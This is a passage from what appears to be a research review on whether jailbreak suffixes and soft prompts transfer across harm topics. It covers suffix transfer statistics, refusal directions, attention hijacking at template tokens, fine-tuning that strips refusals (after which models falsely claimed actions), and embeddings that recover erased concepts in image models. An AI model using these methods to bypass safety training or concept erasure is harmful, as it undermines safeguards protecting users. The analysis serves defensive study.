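These are the factors by which one standard deviation of each predictor multiplies the odds of success, calculated from the published coefficients:

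| Model | Similarity (model's own activations) | Similarity (separate model) | Suffix push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.92 | 1.25 | 13 |
| Vicuna | 1.06 | 1.04 | 18 |
| Llama 2 | 1.86 | 1.21 | 35 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1.31 | 1.17 | 3.6 |

All of these effects are statistically significant, but with 990,000 trials even a tiny effect can reach significance. On Qwen, the factor of 1.92 would raise a 10 percent chance of success to about 18 percent, and the factor of 1.25 would raise it to about 12 percent. On Vicuna, similarity made almost no difference.

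The separate model probably measures topic better. Ball and colleagues took the attacked model's activations from the same layer as the refusal direction, so two requests on unrelated topics could count as similar because the model is about equally likely to refuse them.

### What "weakly" means

Ball and colleagues conclude that similarity predicts transfer only weakly, largely because it explains so little of the variation between trials. They measure this with the marginal $R^2$, the share of the variation in log odds that the predictor explains:

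$$R^2_m=\frac{\beta^2}{\beta^2+\sigma^2+\pi^2/3}.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance due to differences between requests and between suffixes, and $\pi^2/3$, or about 3.3, is the variance a logistic regression assigns to chance. For Qwen, with similarity measured from its own activations, $\beta^2$ is 0.42 and $\sigma^2$ is about 5.1, so $R^2_m$ is 0.048, the highest value for any model. With the separate model's vectors, the highest is 0.006.

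Similarity can therefore noticeably affect the odds yet explain little of the variation, because requests and suffixes differ so much in other ways. In the regressions with the separate model's vectors, those differences account for 60 to 78 percent of the variation. Some requests were vulnerable to many suffixes, and some suffixes worked on many requests, as we would expect if attacks of different strengths acted on one shared mechanism.

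A low $R^2_m$ also doesn't rule out a useful advantage within a topic, because few pairs of requests share a topic. JailbreakBench has ten categories of ten requests, so only nine of the 99 targets for each suffix come from its own category. If sharing a category multiplied the odds of success by 2.7, which adds 1 to the log odds, the resulting variance would be about 0.09 × 0.91 = 0.08, or roughly 1 percent of the total variance on Qwen. An attacker would care about that advantage, but it would hardly show in $R^2_m$. Comparing same-category pairs with other pairs would test concept-specificity better than a regression on similarity.

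### Why the push predicts success better

Ball and colleagues next combined three predictors in one regression: the suffix push, the request's starting position along the refusal direction, and the size of the suffix's effect in all other directions. These predictors and their interactions explained 50 to 69 percent of the variation on three models and 19 percent on Llama 3.2, where few transfers succeeded. Adding similarity, measured from the model's own activations, changed these figures by at most 1.6 percentage points.

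By itself, a request's starting position had a significant effect only on Vicuna. Once the regression accounted for the push, requests that started further towards refusal were significantly harder to jailbreak on every model except Llama 3.2. This fits the margin model, in which success depends on where a request ends up after the push. The effect in other directions was associated with more success on two models and less on the other two.

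The comparison between similarity and push somewhat favours the push. A researcher can calculate the similarity of two requests before attacking the model, but measuring the push requires running the model on the same request and suffix whose outcome is being predicted. Similarity could also work through the push. If a suffix optimised on one fraud request pushed other fraud requests further than malware requests, this effect of topic would appear in the combined regression as an effect of the push. But similarity was also a weak predictor in the earlier regressions, which left out the push.

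On Llama 2, similarity still multiplied the odds by about 1.9 in the combined regression. Requests that the model represents similarly therefore tend to share suffixes for some reason other than the push along $r$. One possible reason is that part of the refusal mechanism is topic-specific, but this similarity measure includes much more than topic.

Another weakness is that the regressions used all 100 requests, including some that Vicuna answered without any suffix. Success on these requests isn't evidence of transfer. The term for the target request should correct for much of this, but it can't distinguish a request that is easy to jailbreak from one the model never refused.

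### A transfer matrix for kinds of harm

Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) compared categories directly in *AnchorRep*, though on a much smaller scale. They optimised 15 text suffixes on single requests from five categories of harm, using five models, then tried each suffix on 29 other requests to a seven-billion-parameter version of Mistral. Of the 435 trials, 51.3 percent succeeded.

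The matrix below gives the success rates in percent. I reconstructed the numbers in brackets, which show how many suffixes and requests each category contains. They reproduce all the published percentages and add up to 15 suffixes and 29 requests.

| Suffix optimised on | Chemical/biological (7) | Cybercrime (7) | Harassment (5) | Harmful (1) | Illegal (8) | Misinformation (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
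| Chemical/biological (3) | 48 | 38 | 53 | 67 | 54 | 67 |
| Cybercrime (3) | 33 | 48 | 60 | 33 | 79 | 100 |
| Harmful (3) | 33 | 38 | 53 | 33 | 71 | 100 |
| Illegal (4) | 43 | 39 | 45 | 50 | 78 | 100 |
| Misinformation (2) | 21 | 29 | 60 | 0 | 56 | 100 |

Wertheizer and colleagues see no advantage for suffixes tested on their own category. The cybercrime suffixes, for example, succeeded in 48 percent of trials on cybercrime but 79 percent of trials on illegal activities. The researchers conclude that the suffixes carry a general signal to comply.

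Requests about illegal activities were easier for every group of suffixes, so we compare different suffixes on the same requests. Same-category suffixes succeeded more often. On chemical and biological requests, suffixes from that category succeeded in 48 percent of trials and the others in 35 percent. The rates were 48 and 37 percent on cybercrime, and 78 and 66 percent on illegal activities. Over all five categories that supplied suffixes, same-category suffixes succeeded in 61 percent of trials, against about 50 percent for other suffixes on the same mix of requests.

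This doesn't establish a topic effect either. The 11-point advantage is a little under two standard errors if we treat all the trials as independent, but they aren't, because each suffix and each request appears in many trials. The chemical and cybercrime suffixes each did better than the other group on their own category, a pattern that would count against a single shared score. But the differences are three and two successes out of 21, and with two to four suffixes per category, one unusually strong suffix could produce them.

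The high success rates between different categories are the clearer result, but Wertheizer and colleagues don't report how often this Mistral model answered the same 29 requests without a suffix. It answered the only misinformation request in 14 of 15 trials, so it may well have answered that one without a suffix too. Transfer was far rarer on other models, at 5.3 percent on a version of Qwen and under 1 percent on Llama 3 and Vicuna. The researchers take this to mean that broad transfer results from weak safety training and isn't a general property of language models.

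### Do less optimised suffixes transfer better?

Wertheizer and colleagues also report that suffixes with a high loss, which looked like failed optimisations, transferred better than those with a low loss, succeeding 71.3 percent of the time compared with 46.3 percent. They suggest that longer optimisation fits a suffix to the wording of its own request. Schwinn and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the poor performance of some soft prompts.

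However, the high-loss group seems to contain only three suffixes, since 71.3 percent is 62 successes in 87 attempts and each suffix was tried on 29 requests. One of the three worked on 27 requests, and without it the group's rate falls to 60 percent. The suffixes also came from different models and requests, so a high loss might reflect a model that is hard to attack, and a suffix that makes progress against such a model could be unusually strong.

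In a better-controlled test, the researchers stopped the optimisation on Mistral at six points and tried the suffixes on eight new requests. Between the shortest and longest runs, the average loss fell from 2.94 to 1.06, while transfer rose from 30.0 to 36.2 percent, a difference of five successes in 80 trials. Longer optimisation didn't reduce transfer here, but it didn't help much either. *Don't Say No* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports a pilot experiment that fits this result, in which the suffix with the lowest loss wasn't the most successful.

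Wertheizer and colleagues infer from the 30 percent that the useful signal appears early in optimisation. Without a baseline, they can't rule out that Mistral would have answered two or three of the eight requests with almost any text after them.

### What the defence shows

*AnchorRep* is mainly about a defence that adds a small set of trainable weights to a model and trains them so that the model's activations on harmful requests no longer resemble those of a second model. With the defence, the success rate across the 435 trials on Mistral fell from 51.3 to 1.8 percent. Wertheizer and colleagues attribute this to the defence removing a direction in the activations that all the suffixes exploit.

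We can't tell from the large drop in attack success what the suffixes had in common, because the drop could have other explanations. Training also pushes the activations on harmful requests towards the refusal direction, and for Mistral it includes examples of refusals. A model that refuses harmful requests more firmly would resist attacks on every topic, whether they used one mechanism or several. In a separate test with suffixes optimised on other models, the researchers left out the part of training that separates the two models' activations. The resulting model still blocked every attack, although it also refused many more harmless requests.

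The results also cannot show that the defence works equally well within and between categories. A rate of 1.8 percent is eight successes in 435 trials, too few to compare the two.

### Training on one kind of harm

*Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) tested transfer between topics by using reinforcement learning to change the weights of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. In this method, the model writes several answers to a harmful request, a second model scores how badly each answer breaks a safety policy, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

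The researchers trained separate copies of these models on six categories: criminal activities, deception, fundamental rights, privacy, security risks, and violence and extremism. Training used only eight requests per copy, all from one category. They then tested the copies on 16 categories, and GPT-4o-mini rated how harmful the answers were on a scale from 1 to 5.

The average rating was about 4.6, and the copies scored only slightly higher on their own category than on the others. If refusal consisted of separate mechanisms and training had disabled only the relevant one, the copies should have kept refusing most requests from other categories. The main exception was training on privacy requests, which didn't produce the same broad compliance.

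The privacy exception could mean that refusals about privacy are partly separate from other refusals. It would also fit the margin model if privacy requests start closer to the threshold, because a small change would then be enough for them but not for harder requests. Kabir and Tiganj did not repeat the training with different random seeds, so the exception could also be due to chance variation in training.

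The small advantage on the training category is hard to interpret because the ratings were already close to the maximum. Tendencies to comply that differ a lot in strength can both produce ratings of nearly 5. Stopping the training earlier, when the models still refused about half of the requests, would make any difference between categories easier to detect.

The ratings also measure willingness to answer more than useful knowledge. In another experiment, Kabir and Tiganj trained the models on a mixture of harms and found that about 24 percent of Qwen's compliant answers and 18 percent of Llama's were invalid.

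Those models had also become more compliant with requests unrelated to harm. When the researchers asked about things that don't exist, the original Llama model went along with the false premise 16 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent after training. For Qwen, the rate rose from 61 to 99 percent. The models also claimed to have carried out actions they couldn't perform. This suggests that the training produced a general tendency to comply. If training on a single category does the same, the resulting compliance might override several separate refusal mechanisms, so broad transfer after fine-tuning doesn't prove that the original model had only one.

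Topic did matter for a different kind of attack. *Hide Your Malicious Goal Into Benign Narratives* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that hiding a request in a harmless article worked better when the article's topic matched the request, though each request had its own article.

### Would soft prompts behave the same way?

These experiments make fully separate refusal mechanisms unlikely, at least in the models where attacks transferred. How well these results predict how soft prompts behave depends on several differences between the methods.

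Text suffixes are usually weaker than attacks that optimise embeddings directly. When Wertheizer and colleagues attacked each of 100 requests separately on Llama 3, text suffixes succeeded on 2 percent and embedding attacks on 68 percent. The gap was smaller on Mistral, where text suffixes succeeded on 76 percent and embedding attacks on 82 percent. A strong attack could push even difficult requests on other topics past the refusal threshold, so soft prompts might transfer more widely than text suffixes.

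But the extra freedom could also make soft prompts more specific. A suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 holds at most about 300 bits, while a 20-vector soft prompt holds up to about 1.3 million bits. The text suffix has much less room for details of one topic, so it may have to rely on something more general. An optimiser that can choose any vectors might find a narrower solution, even where broadly effective soft prompts exist.

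Placement could also matter. A learned prefix might make chemical terms look innocuous without affecting requests about fraud. These tests would not detect this because every suffix came after the request.

In both suffix studies, each suffix was optimised on a single request. The optimiser could have exploited that request's topic, wording or any other feature, yet the suffixes often worked on unrelated requests. But a universal soft prompt optimised on ten queries about one concept could be more closely tied to its topic, because averaging over the queries favours whatever they share.

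On this last point, the reinforcement learning experiment is closer to the case of interest, because each model learned from several requests in one category. Like soft prompt optimisation, it also did not penalise the model for answering requests on other topics, so training could settle on a general change in behaviour if one was easy to find. However, fine-tuning can create a new tendency to comply, whereas a soft prompt has to work with tendencies already in the frozen weights.

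All of these tests concern refusal. A model that has unlearned Harry Potter may give wrong answers for reasons unrelated to how it refuses requests about fraud or malware. Broad transfer between kinds of harm therefore gives little reason to expect that a soft prompt optimised on Harry Potter will recover a different unlearned subject.

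## Measurements inside the model

Different mechanisms can produce the same success rates, so researchers also measure the model's activations while an attack runs, or alter them and see whether the attack still works.

### Why altering activations shows more

*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) trained a linear classifier to recognise ten categories of harm from a model's activations at the last token before the answer. On 982 new requests, the classifier ranked a request from a given category above one from outside it 88.9 to 97.2 percent of the time, depending on the category. So the activations still contain information about a request's subject when the model starts to answer.

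This doesn't show that refusal depends on the subject, because a model doesn't necessarily use everything a classifier can detect. The classifier already averaged 90.3 percent on activations from the first layer, so it may mostly be detecting the request's vocabulary.

Altering activations tests whether the model uses them. If removing a component makes a successful attack fail, the attack needed that component. If copying activations from a successful attack into a failed one makes it succeed, those activations were enough to change the outcome. A random change of the same size serves as a control, since almost any large change can affect the answer.

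### Where text suffixes act

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) applied such tests to text suffixes in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. They collected about 1,200 suffixes for the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, each optimised on a single request, and tried them on 741 harmful requests. A trained classifier graded the answers. Most suffixes worked on more than 2 percent of the requests, and the strongest on 20 to 60 percent.

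The lower figure, 2 percent, is weak evidence of transfer. It is about 15 of the 741 requests, and 520 of the 741 came from AdvBench, which contains many near-copies and also supplied the requests used in optimisation. But 20 percent is about 148 requests, probably too many for near-copies alone to explain. The suffixes are also not all independent, because they came from 300 optimisation runs and include earlier versions from the same runs.

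Template tokens are the formatting tokens between the suffix and the answer. Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked attention from the suffix to one later part of the text at a time, in every layer. Blocking attention to the template tokens made nearly all the attacks fail, while blocking it to other parts, such as the first words of the answer, made them fail only occasionally.

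The researchers repeated the test with a compliant opening already supplied, to check whether the suffix works only by producing that opening. For most suffixes, blocking attention to the template tokens still stopped more than 60 percent of the attacks, so the suffix does more at those tokens than produce the first words.

They then paired 300 failed attacks with successful attacks on the same requests. Copying the attention layers' outputs at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one made most of the failed attacks succeed. Also copying the outputs at the first few answer tokens helped only slightly more.

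An attack that works through these shared tokens could work on any subject. However, the activations at these tokens also contain information about the subject, and the copying experiment always used two attacks on the same request. A better test of transfer between subjects would copy activations from a successful attack on a fraud request into a failed attack on a malware request.

*Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, 2026) concludes from experiments on Llama 2 that refusal is spread over many layers and positions. The Gemma results are compatible with this because they show where the suffix has its effect, not where the whole refusal mechanism lies.

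### How strongly the suffix dominates

At the template tokens, the suffix and the request both contribute to the output of each attention layer. Let $o$ be the layer's output at the last template token, and $o_S$ the part that comes from the suffix. Ben-Tov and colleagues define the suffix's dominance score as

$$D_S=\frac{o_S\cdot o}{\|o\|^2}.$$

The score is the share of the output that comes from the suffix, measured along the output's direction. If the suffix contributes (5, 0) and the request contributes (1, 2), the output is (6, 2). The suffix scores 30/40 = 0.75 and the request 10/40 = 0.25. The scores of all the parts of the input add up to 1.

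On 30 harmful requests, optimised suffixes had over 1.5 times the dominance of other text of similar length, including random words, historical facts and handwritten orders to comply. In successful attacks, the request contributed much less than usual at the last template token, as the attention formula would predict if the suffix took most of the attention. The model can still answer because the answer's tokens can attend to the request directly.

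Suffixes that worked on more requests tended to be more dominant. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between dominance in layer 20 and the share of requests jailbroken was 0.55, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For 100 suffixes on a Qwen 2.5 model, the highest correlation for any layer was 0.62. The pattern held when the researchers measured dominance only in attacks that ended in refusal, so it isn't simply a by-product of the model complying.

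These are correlations, and the way the researchers collected the suffixes could explain part of them. Dominance rises during optimisation, so early versions of a suffix might have both low dominance and low success because the optimiser hadn't finished. Comparing only the final version of each suffix would rule this out.

The score also measures only the size of the suffix's contribution, so two equally dominant suffixes could push the activations in different directions, one of which might help only with fraud. However, Ben-Tov and colleagues found a similar relationship when they measured each suffix's contribution along one fixed direction, the average difference between successful and failed attacks. This suggests that the suffixes share at least part of their effect. Ball and colleagues' finding that a suffix's push along the refusal direction predicts success suggests the same.

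The researchers also tested dominance by reducing it. Out of all the contributions from the user's text to the template tokens, they took the 1 percent with the highest attention weights and scaled them down to a tenth. This requires no knowledge of whether the text contains a suffix. They tested it on 1,500 attacks per model, chosen so that 60 percent succeeded at first:

| Model | Success before (%) | Success after (%) |
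|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 60.0 | 9.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 60.0 | 16.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 60.0 | 23.7 |

Attack success fell by a factor of 2.5 to 6.4, while scores on two tests of ordinary usefulness dropped by at most 2.2 points, so the change probably did not simply damage the model. But optimised suffixes may be fragile. Weakening a random 1 percent of the contributions would show how many attacks fail under any disturbance.

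If a soft prompt works by dominating the template tokens, it should transfer both within and between concepts, because it reduces the influence of the user's request. Ben-Tov and colleagues didn't test transfer separately for each concept, so a suffix that succeeds on 30 percent of requests might work on about 30 percent of the requests about every concept, or on every request about a few concepts.

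### One refusal direction or several

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used optimisation to search for refusal directions, instead of averaging activations as Arditi and colleagues did. Adding the direction had to make the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it had to make the model answer harmful ones while leaving its other answers largely unchanged.

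Many directions met these conditions. The researchers describe them as cones. A cone has $n$ perpendicular directions $b_1,\dots,b_n$ at its edges, and any mixture of them with non-negative weights should also control refusal:

$$r=\lambda_1 b_1+\dots+\lambda_n b_n,\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0.$$

They found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested, although directions sampled from the larger cones were less reliable.

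The directions in a cone may not be separate mechanisms, since removing one changed how strongly a perpendicular one appeared in later layers. The researchers therefore looked for directions that could be removed with almost no effect on the strength of the others throughout the network. They found several, each weaker than the last but still much more effective than a random direction. On a small Gemma 2 model, removing four or more of them together worked better than removing the direction found by the averaging method, so refusal in that model seems to depend on more than one mechanism.

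Inputs can also affect these directions. Text suffixes optimised partly to suppress one of the independent directions did so, and jailbroke the model 36 percent of the time. A soft prompt can presumably do the same.

A model can have several refusal mechanisms without attacks being concept-specific. If each mechanism contributes to refusals on every subject, a soft prompt that disables enough of them will work on every subject. Transfer would fail if one mechanism handled fraud and another handled violence. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised all their directions on the same mixed collection of requests, which favours general directions, and we can't tell from overall success rates whether a direction works better on some subjects. Comparing which requests the model answers after each direction is removed would help to settle whether the mechanisms are subject-specific.

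*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* tried removing separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, as well as one computed from a mixture of all 11. The figures below are the percentages of refused requests, pooled over all kinds, that the model no longer refused:

| Direction removed | Qwen | Llama 3 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| For one kind of refusal | 0.9 to 73.5 | 14.1 to 39.1 | 0 to 14.1 |
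| From the mixture | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |

The mixed direction's success is evidence that all the kinds share a component. If soft prompts behave similarly, one optimised on a single concept might transfer less widely than one optimised on a mixture.

The single-direction results are hard to interpret. They pool all the requests, so they don't show whether each direction works best on its own kind of request. They also fit poorly with the paper's text, which reports that removing the main safety direction made safety refusals collapse. In the table, removing that direction reversed only 1.8 to 14.1 percent of refusals, although six of the 11 kinds concern safety or content policy.

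### Directions tied to a concept

A model might recognise different kinds of harm separately but refuse them all in the same way. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for this in two Llama models and one Qwen model by comparing activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the chat template.

At the end of the request, the activations for harmful requests resembled one another whether or not the model refused. At the last template token, the activations for harmful requests that the model answered looked more like those for harmless requests. Leaving out the template tokens reduced refusals of harmful requests from 96 to 58.9 percent on Llama 3 and by less on the other two models.

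The researchers calculated a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the last template token. To test them, they followed each request by asking the model whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the possible answers. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". The harmfulness direction therefore seems to affect how the model assesses the request, while the refusal direction mainly affects whether it declines.

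The harmfulness directions differed more between categories than the refusal directions did. In the Qwen model, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those of other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal directions (1 means the same direction).

Zhao and colleagues then subtracted harmfulness directions from requests about hate, harassment and violence, and counted how often the model answered "No" to the question about harm:

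| Harmfulness direction subtracted | "No" answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 100 |
| Adult content | 100 |
| Average of all categories | 52 |
| Political campaigning | 32 |

This is some of the clearest evidence for a concept-specific component, because the researchers altered the activations and the model's judgement changed. But they report results from the best layer for each direction, and the table covers only one category of request. The political campaigning direction might be weak on every subject, so we would also need to know its effect on political requests. The test also measures the model's judgement of harm, and the model might still refuse a request it has called harmless.

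The results suggest two ways a soft prompt could jailbreak a model. A soft prompt that suppresses the refusal direction should work on many concepts, since that direction varies little between them. One that makes a request appear harmless could work on new requests about the same concept and related ones but fail on other concepts.

Only a prefix can use the second route at the end of the original request, so learned prefixes could be more concept-specific than the text suffixes that most studies have tested. Optimisation might still lead to the shared route whenever that route lowers the loss faster.

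Models may also differ in what their refusals depend on. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) compared four models and found that refusal depended mainly on harm in two, although the evidence for one of them was only a correlation. In the third, refusal depended on broader moral content, and the fourth gave no clear result. Soft prompts made by the same method might therefore transfer more broadly in one model than in another.

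Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, tested whether two kinds of refusal could fail separately. One concerned harmful content, and the other questions about the model itself, such as requests for its hidden instructions. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In a nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, they switched off the 250 features most closely associated with each kind of refusal:

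| Features switched off | Refusals of harmful requests (%) | Refusals of questions about the model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Harmful content | 55 | 100 |
| Questions about the model | 95 | 35 |

Each alteration mostly affected its own category, which is the pattern sought in the reverse test. Switching off random features had no such effect. If the same were true of two harm topics, a soft prompt could disable refusal for one without disabling it for the other.

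But these tests compared harmful content with questions about the model, not one harm topic with another, and each used only 10 to 20 requests. The drop from 100 to 35 percent also exaggerates the change in behaviour. Formal refusals of questions about the model fell from 65 to 40 percent, as judged by a language model, while evasive replies rose from 35 to 50 percent. Only 10 percent of the replies were neither, so much of the effect was on the wording of the refusal.

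The results also depended on the layer. When Khindkar and Povarova switched off the harmful-content features in a late layer, the model also complied somewhat more with questions about itself. This would fit a model that processes harmful requests and questions about itself separately, with the processing partly merging before it writes its answer. They themselves take the overall pattern as evidence for two distinct circuits.

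### What soft prompts do inside a model

These experiments used text or direct changes to activations. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026) examined learned vectors, though for harmless tasks. It trained four-vector soft prompts on a small Gemma 3 model to imitate the effect of a written instruction, such as one to be concise. The soft prompts closed 97 percent of the gap between the model's outputs with and without the instruction.

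The internal effects were much less similar. At a middle layer, the written instruction activated 532 features of a sparse autoencoder. The soft prompt activated only five of these, mostly features that respond to anomalies and noise. The autoencoder also reconstructed the soft prompt's activations poorly, which suggests that they lay outside the range that ordinary text produces.

A soft prompt can therefore imitate an instruction without producing the same activations at its own positions. This makes it harder to identify a jailbreak's concept from the features it activates. Even if a soft prompt optimised on fraud activates no fraud features, its effect could still be specific to fraud.

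The low overlap is limited evidence that the two inputs activate different features, because it can also occur when the autoencoder finds few features at all. When the target was a literary style, for example, the soft prompt activated only 21 features, all of which were among the target's 3,579. The two inputs might also have similar effects later in the text, such as at the template tokens.

Training the soft prompt inside a sentence frame, such as "Be" followed by the learned vectors, made it easier to interpret. Trained this way, it shared 36 features with the instruction to be concise, and the model answered "Be concise" when asked what the vectors meant. Without the frame, the model's descriptions were vague. When a soft prompt imitated an instruction to answer in Spanish, the model described it in Spanish, so the soft prompt also affected the model's description of it.

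Asking a model to describe a jailbreak could, in principle, show whether the vectors represent something like "Harry Potter" or "answer anyway". The descriptions would need checking, because they can sound plausible without identifying what causes the behaviour. For the literary style, the model's suggestions included a real author but also invented names.

None of these experiments altered activations while a universal soft prompt was jailbreaking a model, so they provide no causal evidence about how such prompts work. Ben-Tov and colleagues' method could provide it. A researcher would optimise one soft prompt on fraud and another on malware, test each on both subjects, and block attention between the soft prompt and either the query or the template tokens. If a soft prompt works by changing how the model represents fraud, blocking attention between it and the query should stop it from working.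 If it acts directly on a shared refusal mechanism at the template tokens, blocking attention there should have a larger effect for both subjects.

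## Learned embeddings that recover erased concepts in image models

The clearest examples of a learned vector tied to one concept come from image models. A single vector can make a model once again generate a subject that developers have tried to erase, such as churches or the style of Van Gogh.

### How developers erase a concept

A text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture remains. A text encoder converts the prompt into vectors that guide every step. To stop a model from drawing churches, for example, developers usually alter the finished model, because retraining it without pictures of churches would be very expensive. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* that earlier methods commonly map the unwanted concept to a fixed neutral one or to an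 empty prompt. When asked for a photo of a church, the altered model draws something else. The alteration changes how the model responds to certain words, but the model may still be able to draw a church.

### One vector for each concept

Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) started this line of research with *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They tested seven erasure methods on four kinds of concept: objects, artistic styles, the likenesses of two film actors, and nudity. For each object or style, they collected six to 30 example images and optimised one new embedding $v$ to represent the concept. They then replaced the concept's name with $v$ in prompts, so "a photo of a church" became "a photo of a $v$".

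To learn the embedding, they added random noise $\epsilon$ to an example image, giving a noisy image $z$, and had the frozen model $f$ predict the noise:

$$\min_v\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon - f(z, c(v))\big\|^2.$$

Here $c(v)$ is the encoded prompt containing $v$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images and noise. The loss is low when the prompt helps the model separate the picture from the noise, and it helps most when $v$ describes what the pictures have in common. The targets here are pictures of the concept itself, whereas universal jailbreaks use the opening words of a compliant answer as targets.

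For objects, an image classifier checked 500 generated pictures of each of ten objects. These are the average percentages in which it recognised the right one:

| Erasure method | Using the object's name | Using the learned embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 0.2 | 60.1 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 3.9 | 44.6 |
| Unified Concept Editing | 2.9 | 59.4 |
| Ablating Concepts | 0.04 | 45.5 |
| Selective Amnesia | 10.6 | 40.3 |
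| Negative Prompt | 28.6 | 76.2 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 23.0 | 79.5 |

The original model scored 77.9 percent. The last two methods only steer image generation and leave the model's weights unchanged, so the concept was certainly still in the model. Across the other five methods, the embeddings raised the average score from 3.5 to 50 percent.

Pham and colleagues conclude that their attack fully circumvents all seven erasure methods, but the results vary by object. The attack recovered parachutes in at least 77 percent of pictures under every method, but it never recovered churches after Forget-Me-Not. The researchers note that some models that resisted the attack also drew poor pictures for unrelated prompts, so a failed attack may reflect general damage to the model.

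For styles, 50 people rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that a picture matched an artist's work. The erased model's average rose from 1.31 when prompted with the artist's name to 3.7 with the learned embedding. The recovered pictures also scored higher than those the original model generated from the artist's name, which suggests that the example images added something to the embedding.

As with soft prompts optimised on full answers, the vector might supply the concept even if the model had never learned it. Pham and colleagues checked this with cartoon and film characters. Optimisation worked much worse for Gwen Stacy and Spider-Man 2099, who rarely or never appear in the training data, than for Sonic and Miles Morales, who appear often. It also worked worse for the digit zero in a small model trained without any zeros. A vector's success therefore depends heavily on what the model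 has learned, but the comparisons were visual, and optimisation may have partly worked even for concepts that were rare or missing in training.

The erased models also placed the recovered concepts in new scenes about as well as the original model did, according to an automatic measure of how well pictures match a description. An embedding for Van Gogh's style, learned on an erased model, produced the style in the original model too. Pham and colleagues infer that erasure moves a concept to a different place in the embedding space. The embedding would also work in both models if it described the style in terms that both can interpret.

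### Reading the vectors as words

In *The Dual Power of Interpretable Token Embeddings*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) restricted the learned embedding to a blend of existing ones:

$$v=\sum_i \alpha_i e_i,\qquad \alpha_i\ge 0,$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding of vocabulary item $i$. A large weight $\alpha_i$ means that the word contributes strongly, so a person can read the vector as a weighted list of words.

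In two models with churches erased, the prominent words included "abbey", "Mary" and "kirk", a Scottish word for a church. In two others, where the erasure was less thorough, "church" itself was prominent. The lists for Van Gogh included his own name and Monet's. The researchers conclude that erasure weakens a concept's link with its own name more than its links with related words.

But the most prominent words make up only a small part of each vector. In one church embedding, it took the 547 largest weights to reach 90 percent of the sum of squared weights. The restriction also guarantees that the vector is a blend of words, so the lists don't show how an unrestricted embedding works.

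### Other prompts, starting noises and erased models

Chen, Zhang and colleagues learned five embeddings per concept, each at right angles to the others, and tried them on 900 combinations of prompt and starting noise. The original model draws the concept in all of these. An attack counted as successful if any of the five embeddings brought the concept back. The table gives the success rates in percent, where ESD is Erased Stable Diffusion and SPM is a more recent erasure method:

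| Concept | Model tested | Concept's name | Embeddings learned on this model | Embeddings learned on ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | ESD | 9.3 | 91.3 | |
| Church | Forget-Me-Not | 51.6 | 97.8 | 92.9 |
| Church | Unified Concept Editing | 6.6 | 82.7 | 83.8 |
| Church | SPM | 43.8 | 84.9 | 92.0 |
| Van Gogh | ESD | 5.8 | 81.0 | |
| Van Gogh | Forget-Me-Not | 21.6 | 96.3 | 72.7 |
| Van Gogh | Unified Concept Editing | 71.4 | 98.3 | 88.9 |
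| Van Gogh | SPM | 43.8 | 82.8 | 86.9 |

The embeddings had five chances per combination, while the concept's name had one. This probably doesn't explain much of the difference, because a single unrestricted embedding of the kind Pham and colleagues used recovered churches 77 to 98 percent of the time on the same combinations. Some objects were harder to recover. On ESD, the five embeddings for the tench, a freshwater fish, succeeded only 26.7 percent of the time.

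Embeddings transferred between erased models better in some directions than in others. Those learned on ESD worked well on the other erased models, but those learned on Unified Concept Editing succeeded on ESD only 42.4 percent of the time for churches and 48.6 percent for Van Gogh. In the original model, embeddings from all four erased models succeeded between 84 and 93 percent of the time for these two concepts. All of these models come from the same version of Stable Diffusion and share its text encoder, so a vector has similar effects in each. Separately trained language models do not share an embedding space in this way.

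### Blocking the learned directions

Chen, Zhang and colleagues also built a defence by learning a larger set of embeddings for the concept and removing the component along those directions from every word embedding in the vocabulary. With 20 directions removed from the Unified Concept Editing model, the success rate of their own attack fell from 82.7 to 5.2 percent for churches and from 98.3 to 29.4 percent for Van Gogh. The success rate of an attack that optimises ordinary text fell less, from 61.7 to 39.8 percent for churches and from 100 to 52.8 percent for Van Gogh. The quality of harmless pictures hardly changed.

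The defence did much worse against unrestricted embeddings, even though the researchers removed the same directions from the attacking vector itself. In a model with nudity erased, removing 100 directions lowered the attack's success rate only from 85 to 76 percent. Getting it below 10 percent took about 390 directions, around half of the embedding's 768 dimensions, and picture quality had already deteriorated badly by 350. An unrestricted vector can apparently evoke a concept in ways that the word lists miss. Beerens, Richardson and colleagues (2025) similarly report in *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* that embeddings which recover a concept exist near any random prompt embedding, so the concept doesn't seem to be confined to one region of the embedding space.

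### Removed or only hard to reach

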